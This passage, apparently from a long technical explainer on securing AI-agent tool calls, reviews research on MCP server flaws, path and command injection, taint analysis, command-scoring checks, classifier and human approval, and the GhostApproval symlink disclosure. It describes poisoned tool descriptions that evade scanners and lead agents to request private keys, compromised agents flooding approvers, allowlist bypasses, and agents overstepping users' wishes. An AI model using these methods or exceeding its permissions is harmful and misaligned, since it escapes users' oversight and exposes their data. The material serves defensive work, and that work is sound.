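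Ordinary scanners missed most mismatches. Of the 197 mismatches Shi and colleagues confirmed among the 400 tools, the security company Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 as a problem of some kind, and MCP-Shield flagged 21. The comparison favours DCIChecker because its own results determined which tools went into the sample, and because the other two scanners were designed to find attacks rather than inaccurate descriptions.

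Even a perfect comparison would miss some unsafe tools, because a dangerous function can have an accurate description, as with the unrestricted tool that "reads a text file". Shi and colleagues say they did not look for general vulnerabilities in the code.

Better tool descriptions might prevent some unsafe calls. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities from 45 MCP servers and examined whether tool descriptions give models enough security guidance. Ananto and colleagues cite it for rewriting descriptions to steer agents away from unsafe calls. The executor would still accept a dangerous value from a model that ignored the guidance.

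### When the description causes the bad argument

Dai and colleagues show that tool-argument attacks can start in a tool's description, so they concern description scanners as well as people who test code. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a harmless project report. An attacker has changed the file-reading tool's description, but not its code or schema, and this makes the model ask for a private login key instead of the report.

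To carry out the attack, an attacker must control a tool's description, which they could do by publishing a copy of a popular server with altered text. Dai and colleagues tested the attack on 109 tasks from three benchmarks, using six models and five detectors. The detectors were Cisco's scanner, Agent Scan, MCP-Shield and two models trained to recognise prompt injection.

They compared their attack with several others, including three crude ones that added stock phrases ordering the model to obey. The new attack used wording that resembled ordinary documentation. In the table, a description counts as flagged if at least one of the five detectors caught it:

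| Benchmark | Crude descriptions flagged | Subtle descriptions flagged | Success of the subtle attack despite the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSB | 100% | 0% | 93.8% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 100% | 0% | 81.5% |
| MCPTox | 100% | 18.7% | 63.8% |

The detection rates are for attacks on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and the success rates are averages over all six.

Scanning stopped the crude attacks only because different detectors caught different ones. MCP-Shield caught every example of one crude attack but at most 10.7% of the other two. PromptGuard 2, one of the trained models, caught every example of those two but at most 2.7% of the first.

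The subtle attack was least successful on MCPTox, where users gave exact values such as the full path of a report. In the other benchmarks, users didn't specify the value, which made it easier for the tool description to supply one. Naming the exact file or recipient in a request therefore gives some protection, although the attack still worked more than half the time.

These success rates may not apply to the strongest models. The six models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the weakest GPT-5.6 model in Gray Swan's benchmark, and five models from the Qwen, Llama and Muse families. None came from Anthropic. The first two benchmarks also appear small, since their percentages fit totals of only 16 and 18 tasks.

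Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to resist the attack, using examples of poisoned descriptions. The attack's success rate fell from 84.4% to 37.8%, but the model also became worse at choosing the right tool for harmless requests, with its score falling from 93.3% to 78.0%.

The attack still succeeded in 81.2%, 66.7% and 50.7% of cases on the three benchmarks when the detectors were combined with three other defences, including a filter on tool arguments. Dai and colleagues explain that most of these defences use a model to judge whether a call looks legitimate given the tool's description. An attacker who wrote the description can make the wrong value look legitimate.

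An executor restricted to a project directory would still block access to a login key stored elsewhere. A payment tool can't restrict recipients as simply, because almost any account could be the right one. For such tools, scanning descriptions before the model reads them remains worthwhile, even if it catches only the cruder attacks.

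## Making each tool treat its arguments as untrusted input

The executor should treat tool arguments as untrusted input, because it has no way to check who influenced them. Web servers handle data from browsers the same way. A web shop that calculates prices in the customer's browser has to recalculate them on its server, because the customer can change anything the browser sends. Security engineers therefore design the server to stay within its limits whatever data it receives.

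`read_note` needs one rule, that it opens files under `/work/notes` and nowhere else, whatever the model intended.

Most of these flaws are familiar, so developers can fix them with methods that predate AI agents. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* classes 43 of the 53 published MCP vulnerabilities it covers as taint-style, meaning that an untrusted value reached a sensitive operation such as opening a file or starting a program. Command injection accounted for 27 and path traversal for nine. The NSA guidance refers to existing entries for command and code injection in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

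### Keeping a path inside its directory

An executor can contain a path in three steps:

1. Find the canonical path, with every `..` and symbolic link resolved.
2. Compare it with the permitted directory one whole name at a time, so that `/work/notes-private` doesn't pass for `/work/notes`.
3. Open the file in a way that leaves no chance to swap it after the check.

A program that checks a file name and then opens the same name makes the operating system look it up twice. If someone replaces the file with a link between the two lookups, the program checks one file and opens another. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race in *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*. Developers can easily overlook such races. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* describes one in the Linux distribution NixOS that let an attacker keep write access to files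 that nobody should have been able to change.

An attacker can win the race only by changing the file system while the tool is running. In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a post on the Go programming language's blog, Neil (2025) says that checking the path beforehand can be enough if attackers can't access the local file system. Agents often don't meet that condition, since they may have a second tool that writes files or unpacks archives. Neil gives archives as one way a hostile link can arrive.

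Linux has a system call, `openat2`, that resolves, checks and opens a path in one operation. Corbet (2019), writing for the Linux news site LWN, explains that its immediate purpose was to let a program safely open a path that an attacker might control. Attempts to make the older calls safer went back at least to 2014. The program first opens the permitted directory, then gives the kernel that open directory, the untrusted path and one or more restrictions. The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* lists these among others:

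| Restriction | Effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | The call fails if any step of the path leaves the directory | It also fails for an absolute link that leads back inside |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | The kernel treats the directory as the top of the file system | An absolute path may open a different file from the one the model meant |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | The call fails if any part of the path is a symbolic link | Users can't organise their files with links |
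| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | The call fails if the path crosses into another mounted file system | Directories that an operator mounted on purpose become unreachable |

For a notes tool, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is usually the best fit, because it allows harmless links within the directory. The manual advises adding `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS`. Magic links are special entries, mostly under `/proc`, and one inside a container may refer to something outside it.

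The kernel returns one error when a path would lead outside the directory and another when it can't rule out an escape because something changed during the lookup. A program may retry after the second error, but it must not fall back to an ordinary open. Anthropic's Filesystem server had a similar bug, in which the error handler approved a path that the main check had refused.

`openat2` has been available since Linux 5.6. According to the manual, the usual C library, glibc, has no wrapper for it, so programs have to call the kernel directly or use another library that does. Go has offered a portable alternative called `os.Root` since version 1.24. As a rule of thumb, Neil says code that joins a fixed directory to a filename from outside should probably use `os.Root`. According to Go's documentation, it doesn't block mounted directories, special files under `/proc` or device files, so an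 operator still has to keep those out of the permitted directory.

JavaScript developers have fewer options, because Node.js has no equivalent of these calls in its file functions. Miggo's *CVE 2025 53110* describes two measures that Anthropic's Filesystem server uses instead. The server creates files in a mode that fails if a file or link with that name already exists. To change an existing file, it writes a temporary file and renames it over the old one, which replaces a link instead of following it. Both measures protect only the last name in the path, so an attacker who could swap a directory earlier in the path might still redirect the write.

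### A safer `read_note`

On Linux, the repaired tool can leave all three steps to a single `openat2` call:

```
at startup:
    notes = open the directory /work/notes

read_note(path):
    file = openat2(notes, path, read only,
                   RESOLVE_BENEATH + RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
    if the call failed:                refuse
    if file is not an ordinary file:   refuse
    return the contents of file
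```

The model now supplies a path relative to the notes directory. Suppose it makes three calls:

- **`monday.txt`**: The kernel finds the file in the notes directory and opens it. The tool returns Monday's notes.
- **`../payroll/salaries.csv`**: The two dots lead out of the notes directory at the first step. The call fails, and the tool refuses the request without opening the payroll file.
- **`summary`**: The name is inside the notes directory, but it is a symbolic link to the salary file. The kernel follows the link, finds that it leads outside, and the call fails.

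Replacing `summary` with a link at the last moment wouldn't help an attacker, because the tool never checks a name and then opens the file again by that name. The tool also runs the second test on the file it has already opened. The harmless path `2026/../monday.txt` still works if the `2026` directory exists.

The tool doesn't detect hard links, which give one file two equally valid names. If the payroll file also has a name inside `/work/notes`, the kernel treats it as a file in that directory, so the file's permissions have to stop the tool from accessing it.

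### Passing values to another program

`search_notes` starts a separate search program. A safe version fixes everything except the values the model needs to choose:

```
search_notes(text, whole_words, max_results):
    refuse unless text is a string
    refuse unless whole_words is true or false
    refuse unless max_results is a whole number from 1 to 100

    arguments = ["--plain-text", "--limit", max_results]
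    if whole_words:  add "--whole-words" to arguments
    add "--", text, "/work/notes" to arguments

    run the search program with arguments, without a shell
```

When a tool runs a search program without a shell, punctuation in the model's text can't start another command. Placing the argument separator `--` before that text makes the program treat it as something to search for rather than as an option, even if it begins with a hyphen. Trail of Bits gives an example for the search program ripgrep, with every option fixed before the separator and the model's text after it.

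A separator protects an argument only if the program accepts the separator before that argument. Git uses `--` to mark where version names end and file names begin, so the separator can't protect version names, which come before it. Version names need their own check, like the one in Anthropic's repaired Git server.

The other two arguments are typed choices. The model can turn on whole-word matching or change the number of results, but it can't add an option the developer hasn't considered. A free-text `options` argument would be more flexible but would allow flag injection again.

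Sun and colleagues found a flaw in lanhu-mcp, a server that handles project messages. One of its tools extracted a project number from a web address and used it in a file path. The developer expected digits, but the code didn't check the type and accepted any text, so a crafted "number" could make the path lead to another directory. Accepting only digits would prevent this.

A tool can also check its arguments for the wrong danger. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes mcp-server-text-editor, a text editor for agents that required an absolute path and then inserted it into a shell command to list a directory. An absolute path can still contain punctuation that a shell interprets, so a request to view a folder could run a program on the host. Listing the directory through a file-system function would avoid using a shell.

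Sun and colleagues consider passing arguments separately the strongest of the common repairs, because it removes the place where injection happens. An allowlist protects the tool only if every value on it is safe, and a path check has to run after all the steps that change the path.

Untrusted input can also reach a tool from sources other than its arguments. In search-solodit-mcp, a server for looking up published vulnerability reports, the model supplied only a report's name. The server fetched the report from a website and ran part of the response as JavaScript with `eval`, so anyone who controlled that response could have run code on the server, even if the name was valid. Decoding the response as data fixes this.

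### Following a value through the code

Developers can search for these flaws with taint analysis, which follows an untrusted value through a program without running it. The analyst specifies where untrusted values enter (sources), which operations are sensitive (sinks) and which checks make a value safe. An early version of `search_notes` shows the idea:

```
search_notes(text):                             text is tainted
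    query = trim(text)                          query is tainted
    command = "search " + query + " /work/notes"    command is tainted
    run_in_shell(command)                       report this path
```

Trimming spaces doesn't make the text safe, so the taint carries over to `query` and then to `command`. Hou and colleagues define such steps as rules. In the notation below, τ(*x*) = α means that the value *x* carries taint of kind α:

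```
τ(y) = α   and   x := y                  ⟹   τ(x) = α
τ(aᵢ) = α  and   call f(a₁, …, aₙ)       ⟹   τ(pᵢ) = α
τ(v) = α   and   K(v)                    ⟹   report a candidate path
```

The first rule covers assignment. The second carries taint into a function, from the argument *aᵢ* to the parameter *pᵢ*. The third reports a data-flow path when a tainted value reaches a sensitive operation *K*. An analyser then discards data-flow paths that include an effective check, such as resolving a file path to its canonical form and comparing it with the permitted directory.

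The rules are simple, but an analyser must first identify where outside input enters the code. MCP servers register their tools in many ways, and some send every call through one general function that picks the code to run by name. An analyser built for ordinary websites may not treat the arguments of these calls as outside input.

Hou and colleagues built an analyser called MCP-BiFlow to recognise these patterns and compared it with four others on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities:

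| Analyser | Vulnerabilities found, of 32 |
|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| CodeQL, default rules | 1 |

The team that built the winning program also chose the test cases, and MCPScan can't analyse several of them. The test included no safe code, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

MCP-BiFlow scanned 15,452 servers and reported 549 groups of possible flaws, from which manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. False alarms were the main difficulty, and many of the rejected reports involved web requests whose destination the user didn't control. Of the confirmed paths, 88 ended in `execAsync` or `execSync`, which in Node.js typically pass a line of text to a shell. A developer with little time could start by searching a server's code for those two names.

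### What VIPER-MCP measured

VIPER-MCP, published by Sun and colleagues in May 2026, adds a test to the taint analysis. When the program finds a suspicious path in a server's code, it runs the server, has an agent call the tool, and monitors the sensitive operation. It reports the path only if a value from the call reaches that operation.

The team scanned 39,884 open-source repositories containing MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received CVE identifiers by the time of the paper. All 106 produced an observable effect through an agent.

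That is roughly one vulnerability for every 376 repositories, but the real rate is probably much higher. VIPER-MCP looks only for command injection, path traversal and requests to forbidden network addresses, and it can't confirm anything on a server it can't run. Ananto and colleagues, who called tools directly, found 64 path traversals on 273 servers.

Sun and colleagues observed that models often tidied up strange values before sending them, for example by restoring an ordinary project number. A developer who tests a tool only by chatting with an agent could therefore miss a flaw, so it is better to test the executor directly as well.

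To measure errors, the team used 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two security experts had judged free of them:

| Program | Safe servers wrongly flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

The overall miss rate understates how often VIPER-MCP misses flaws, since 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the test only because VIPER-MCP had found them. The ten it missed must be among the other 63, whose flaws were already public, so its miss rate on that group is about 16%, still far lower than either rival's overall rate. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that the program doesn't look for, such as SQL injection.

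Only VIPER-MCP analysed the server's code in this comparison. MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server, and Cisco's scanner judged tools by their descriptions and other server information. The results show that analysing code is a better way to find flaws in it than these two methods, but not that VIPER-MCP is better than other code analysers.

Its static stage runs on CodeQL, which found only one of Hou and colleagues' 32 cases with its default rules. Sun and colleagues added 1,232 lines of rules describing how MCP servers receive and use arguments. Organisations that already use CodeQL may therefore get better results by adding rules for MCP. In a sample of 500 servers, the static stage took an average of 83 seconds per server, and the whole process took about 15 minutes.

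### The cost of repairing each tool

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that the available repairs for vulnerabilities changed an average of 203.6 lines across 3.3 files. Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days after disclosure to repair a vulnerability. Those still unrepaired when the study ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

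A few very large changes can raise an average, and a repair like the one for `read_note` takes only a few lines. But even a small repair requires the developer to understand the danger. Four of the 41 repairs (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. In Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, the maintainer blocked private network addresses after a report that the tool could reach internal services. A user then pointed out that the new check, which came from another project, had the same gaps as that project.

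The study proposes SpellSmith, an alternative that requires less work. It adds security warnings to tool descriptions and asks the model to reconsider each call. On 792 attack prompts, it reduced the share that succeeded at least once from 63.89% to 0.13%. The test used only one older model, GPT-4o. It also contained only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many legitimate requests SpellSmith would block. Warning of the wrong vulnerability, without asking the model to reconsider, still reduced the rate to 12.75%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the model more cautious in general. SpellSmith could be useful while an operator waits for a repair, but the flaw remains for any client that connects without it.

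### Tools that exist to run anything

All these repairs require the developer to specify which arguments are valid. That isn't possible for a shell or Python tool, because its purpose is to run whatever it receives. A command that deletes a folder of temporary files has the same form as one that deletes finished work. Taint analysis doesn't help either, since every argument is supposed to reach the sensitive operation. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools from their count, so VIPER-MCP's low error rates don't apply to them.

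This is a serious objection, because these tools are among the most useful an agent can have. The usual reply is to work out what the agent needs the general tool for and offer narrower tools for those tasks:

| Task | Narrow tool | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Find notes about a budget | `search_notes` with a few typed choices | Searching elsewhere, or combining the search with other commands |
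| Add up costs | A calculator that accepts a formula | Handling irregular data or drawing a chart |
| Run a project's tests | `run_tests` with a fixed command | Running one test with unusual settings |

LangChain made this kind of change when it replaced Python with a formula evaluator in its arithmetic component. This worked because the component only had to do arithmetic.

Trail of Bits explains that developers prefer existing command-line programs to writing their own versions because the existing programs are fast and well tested and let teams release features sooner. A narrow tool can keep much of this advantage by running the same program with a fixed set of arguments. Developers can also reuse the code that checks arguments across tools and review it in one place.

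The lasting drawback of narrow tools is that they make an agent less flexible. An agent with a shell can combine programs in ways nobody planned, which is often how it solves an unfamiliar problem. If it has only narrow tools, it has to stop when the right one doesn't exist, and someone has to write, test and maintain each addition. If users keep running into missing features, developers will be tempted to add a free-text option for special cases, which makes the narrow tool a general one again.

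Some tools can also do more than their arguments suggest. `run_tests` takes no arguments, but it runs whatever code is in the project's test files. If the agent can edit those files, it can run any program by writing a test that launches it. Checking arguments wouldn't prevent this, because a coding agent is supposed to write and run tests.

An assistant that reads notes and answers questions can probably do without a shell, but a coding agent has to run code it has just written, so the operating system has to limit that code by isolating it. Narrow tools are still useful to a coding agent for actions that reach outside the sandbox, such as sending a message or publishing a release.

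## Checking or approving each call before it runs

An operator often can't rewrite the tools an agent uses, because some MCP servers run on another company's machines and others have no active maintainer. The operator can still put a call check in front of such a tool to refuse dangerous calls. One check in the agent framework can cover every tool, so a rule against paths outside `/work/notes` would protect the one-line version of `read_note` even if its developer never fixed it.

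A check that runs before each call can inspect the actual argument values, which a scanner of tool descriptions never receives. It can also use information that the executor lacks. For example, a payment tool has to accept almost any account, but a check could compare the account in the call with the one the user named. Most calls are harmless, so the check can allow them automatically and require a person's approval only for the few that delete files, spend money or send data elsewhere.

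The drawback is that the check has to predict what another program will do with a value. If the notes are on a remote server, a check on the user's computer may have no way to find out whether `summary` is an ordinary file or a symbolic link. The common kinds of check make that prediction in different ways:

| Check | How it decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Compares the call with a list of approved commands | Fast and predictable | One entry can approve far more than its author intended |
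| Rule-based command analysis | Breaks a command into parts and scores them | Fast, repeatable and easy to audit | Misses dangers that its rules don't cover |
| Model classifier | Asks a language model whether the call is acceptable | Can take the user's request into account | Makes errors that are hard to predict |
| Approval by a person | Shows someone the call and waits for an answer | The person knows what they wanted | People stop reading, and the prompt may mislead them |

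### How broad allowlists become

Trail of Bits bypassed three agents' approval rules by using the options of permitted programs. The rules that users write are often broader still. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node.js to run anything, which is nearly the same in practice.

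A permission rule also stays in effect after the situation it was written for has passed. If a user allows Python so that the agent can run one trusted script, the agent can still run Python days later, just after reading a stranger's document. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of permission systems in which Michael and Roesner found this problem.

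According to the Japanese technology site @IT, the documentation for the code editor Cursor now describes its allowlist as best-effort and warns that attackers can bypass it. The security company Pillar Security wants the industry to abandon allowlists and give agents full command access only inside an isolated environment. Trail of Bits, by contrast, still sees some use for a short allowlist.

### How CARE scores a command

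A rule-based check can examine the whole command instead of only its name. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind for Linux shell commands. It receives the command, the locations of the workspace and home directory, and enough information about the file system to resolve symbolic links. It doesn't receive the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning. Planted text claiming that a command is legitimate therefore can't affect the result, but the check also can't account for what the user wanted.

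CARE processes each command in four steps:

1. **Normalise the text.** A shell accepts many spellings of the same command. CARE removes wrappers that start one shell inside another, simplifies quotation marks, decodes some encoded text and undoes simple disguises. It never runs any part of the command, and it keeps the original text for comparison.
2. **Score the parts.** A parser turns the command into a tree, from which CARE calculates four scores between 0 and 1.
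3. **Combine the scores.** A low total means the command may run, and a high one means that CARE refuses it.
4. **Settle borderline cases.** CARE refuses a borderline command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, for example if the command touches a file that holds passwords or keys. It sends the rest to a language model, with instructions to refuse when in doubt.

The score for meaning depends on the type of command. Reading a file scores 0, fetching data from a network 0.40 and destroying data 1. The path score depends on both the location and the action, so reading an ordinary system settings file scores 0.10 and changing it scores 0.70. The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known dangerous commands, most of them based on public catalogues. The structure score rises when, for instance, a command feeds text straight into an interpreter. The total is

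```
score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

below 0.15:      allow
0.15 to 0.35:    borderline
0.35 or more:    refuse
```

One of the examples in the study is a developer who copies finished files to another machine. The command uses the network (0.40) and matches a rule about transfers between machines (0.75), while the other two scores are zero:

```
0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345
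```

That is just under the limit for refusal. The language model judged the copy to be routine, and CARE let it run.

If the parser fails on a command that contains high-risk terms, CARE rejects the command. Without that rule, an attacker could get past the check by writing a command the parser can't parse.

### What CARE caught and missed

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. Most of the dangerous ones came from two public collections of security tests, and most of the harmless ones came from a collection that pairs commands with descriptions of everyday tasks. They tuned the thresholds on 1,313 other commands and kept close variants of a command out of the test.

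CARE stopped 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and three of the harmless ones (0.91%). The average delay was 2.32 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice. The team ran other checks on the same commands:

| Check | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| The check by Shan and colleagues, rebuilt for shell commands | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
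| A language model asked about every command | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE's rules without the language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

Granite Guardian caught more, but it also blocked nearly half of the harmless commands, which would make an agent hardly usable. The comparison puts Granite Guardian at a disadvantage, because its makers designed it to judge the safety of text rather than shell commands.

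CARE did worst on commands that left the workspace, the kind that matters most here. It stopped 62.5% of these 80 commands, compared with 92.1% of those aimed at passwords and keys. The category labels are approximate, but a low rate makes sense because whether a path is forbidden depends on what the operator meant the agent to reach. CARE's standard categories cover key files and system directories, so a command to read `/work/payroll/salaries.csv` would probably pass unless the operator had marked that directory as sensitive.

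CARE also did worse on data from other sources. Its published scores imply that it stopped 41 of 69 commands based on the GTFOBins catalogue and 66 of 123 from a public archive of exploits. It refused 8% to 13% of the harmless commands in those tests, some of which the team had picked because they looked dangerous. On the exploit archive, the 22 simple text patterns did better overall than CARE.

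In another test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to malicious requests. Without a check, 74.8% of them ran successfully in a sandbox. With CARE's rules alone, 37.3% passed the check and ran successfully. Adding a language model to the check raised this to 52.5%, because the model released commands that the rules would have stopped. The same model had written the commands, which may have made it more lenient towards them. The rules alone are the better choice for an operator who cares more about stopping attacks than about avoiding interruptions.

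When few commands are dangerous, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more mistaken refusals than correct ones. Liu and colleagues calculate that if one command in a hundred were dangerous, then in 10,000 commands CARE would correctly stop 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and refuse about 90 harmless ones.

CARE checks each command separately, so it may miss an attack that uses one command to download a program, a second to make it executable and a third to run it. It also can't prevent another program from changing a file after the check but before the command runs. Liu and colleagues present CARE as an addition to a sandbox.

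### A model that reviews each call

A language model can check what CARE's rules leave out, such as whether the user asked for the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's calls in place of a person. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a wrong decision, and the output of tools, which might contain planted instructions.

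If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, removing the output prevents the classifier from checking whether the number came from the lookup or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection.

Claude Code allows searches, file reads and edits within the project directory without running the classifier. The classifier checks all other calls in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the calls that the first one flagged. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

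The full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

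Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier in response to tests by the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts and had no success against three Claude models with the classifier on. The models themselves account for most of that result, since the average success rate was only 0.09% without the classifier. An attack that fools the agent may also fool its reviewer, as the AI Now Institute found with two coding agents that had automatic approval.

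### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers each worked on coding tasks in a test environment. During the work, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

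Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught six commands that the classifier would have let through, so asking a person as well would have added very little.

These are the best measurements of approval fatigue so far, but they come from the company that sells the classifier. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would have interrupted harmless work in those sessions.

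Two smaller, independent studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said that they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 105 of them, failures of user review contributed to the damage. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those 105 reports, and the prompt had given them too little information in 31, with some reports counted in both groups. A typical prompt shows that the agent is asking to run a setup script, but not which files the script will change.

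*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust. If a product turned many hurried approvals into a permanent rule, it would be treating the user's fatigue as a preference.

Approval seems to work better when the agent asks less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished change. But users may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

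Narrower grants can also reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a version of "Always Allow" that covers only specific resources rather than everything a tool can do. Participants chose it 3.5 times as often as the unrestricted version in the comparison system, and the grants settled 41.9% of later calls without another prompt. For the notes agent, such a grant might cover reading files under `/work/notes` but not writing them.

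A compromised agent can exploit an approver's fatigue by flooding them with repeated requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found no limit on repeated requests within a run in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could measure this. They recommend capping the number of requests, merging duplicates and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. Even with these limits, flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver. Claude Code's auto mode has a related limit, handing the decision to a person after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session.

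Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends using the mode in isolated environments. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This division of work is sensible because people are more likely to read prompts if they see only two a day.

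### The approved call must be the call that runs

Even a good check gives no protection if the call that runs is different from the one it approved. Kodathala and colleagues base their approach on European payment rules, under which the code a customer uses to approve an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee shown on the screen.

Their design applies the same idea to tool calls. A gateway that the agent can't alter converts the call *q* into a standard description Δ and calculates a digest *h*, a short value that in practice changes whenever the description does:

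```
Δ = Canon(q)
h = H(Δ)

run Δ′ only if H(Δ′) = h
```

The gateway builds the approval prompt from Δ and asks the user to approve the call on a phone. If the user approves, the phone signs *h* and the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call. The agent can add an explanation to the prompt, but only in a box marked as untrusted. The team also audited existing agent runtimes and found that the call could change after approval in four of the eight runtimes where they could test this.

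The source of the prompt's text matters as much as the digest. In one test, a compromised agent tried to send a report to the user's manager with a hidden copy to an outsider. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they read the agent's description and all refused it when they read the gateway's. Across all the tests, the gateway's prompts raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the figures don't show how much a better prompt would help a tired user.

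### GhostApproval and the dispute over it

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports that six coding assistants failed to meet this condition. Wiz gave each one a project in which an ordinary-looking settings file was a symbolic link to a sensitive file outside the project. Editing the settings could then let an attacker log in to the developer's computer.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July |
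|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report, but newer versions resolve links and warn the user |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
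| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

In Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code, the user approved an edit to a file that was actually a link, and the product changed the file it pointed to. In some of the tests, the agent's reasoning included the link's target, but the approval prompt did not. Wiz advises developers to resolve links before showing a prompt, to warn clearly when the real file is outside the workspace, and to write nothing until the user approves. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, there is no evidence that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack.

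Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product aims to resist. Users have to confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts work in it, and the user had also approved the edit. On this view, the user is responsible for spotting a malicious project. This argument is partly convincing, because a project that a developer trusts can already contain build scripts that run any code.

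The user's approval of the edit is the weaker half of the argument. The user agreed to change a settings file in the project, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the change would be written anywhere else. If trusting the directory were enough to authorise every later write, Claude Code wouldn't need to ask about individual edits. Wiz similarly argues that consent requires accurate information, though it doesn't claim to have settled the question. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz was not independent of one of the vendors.

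The companies also differ on the dates. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files, so users should have at least that version.

### Parsing a call once

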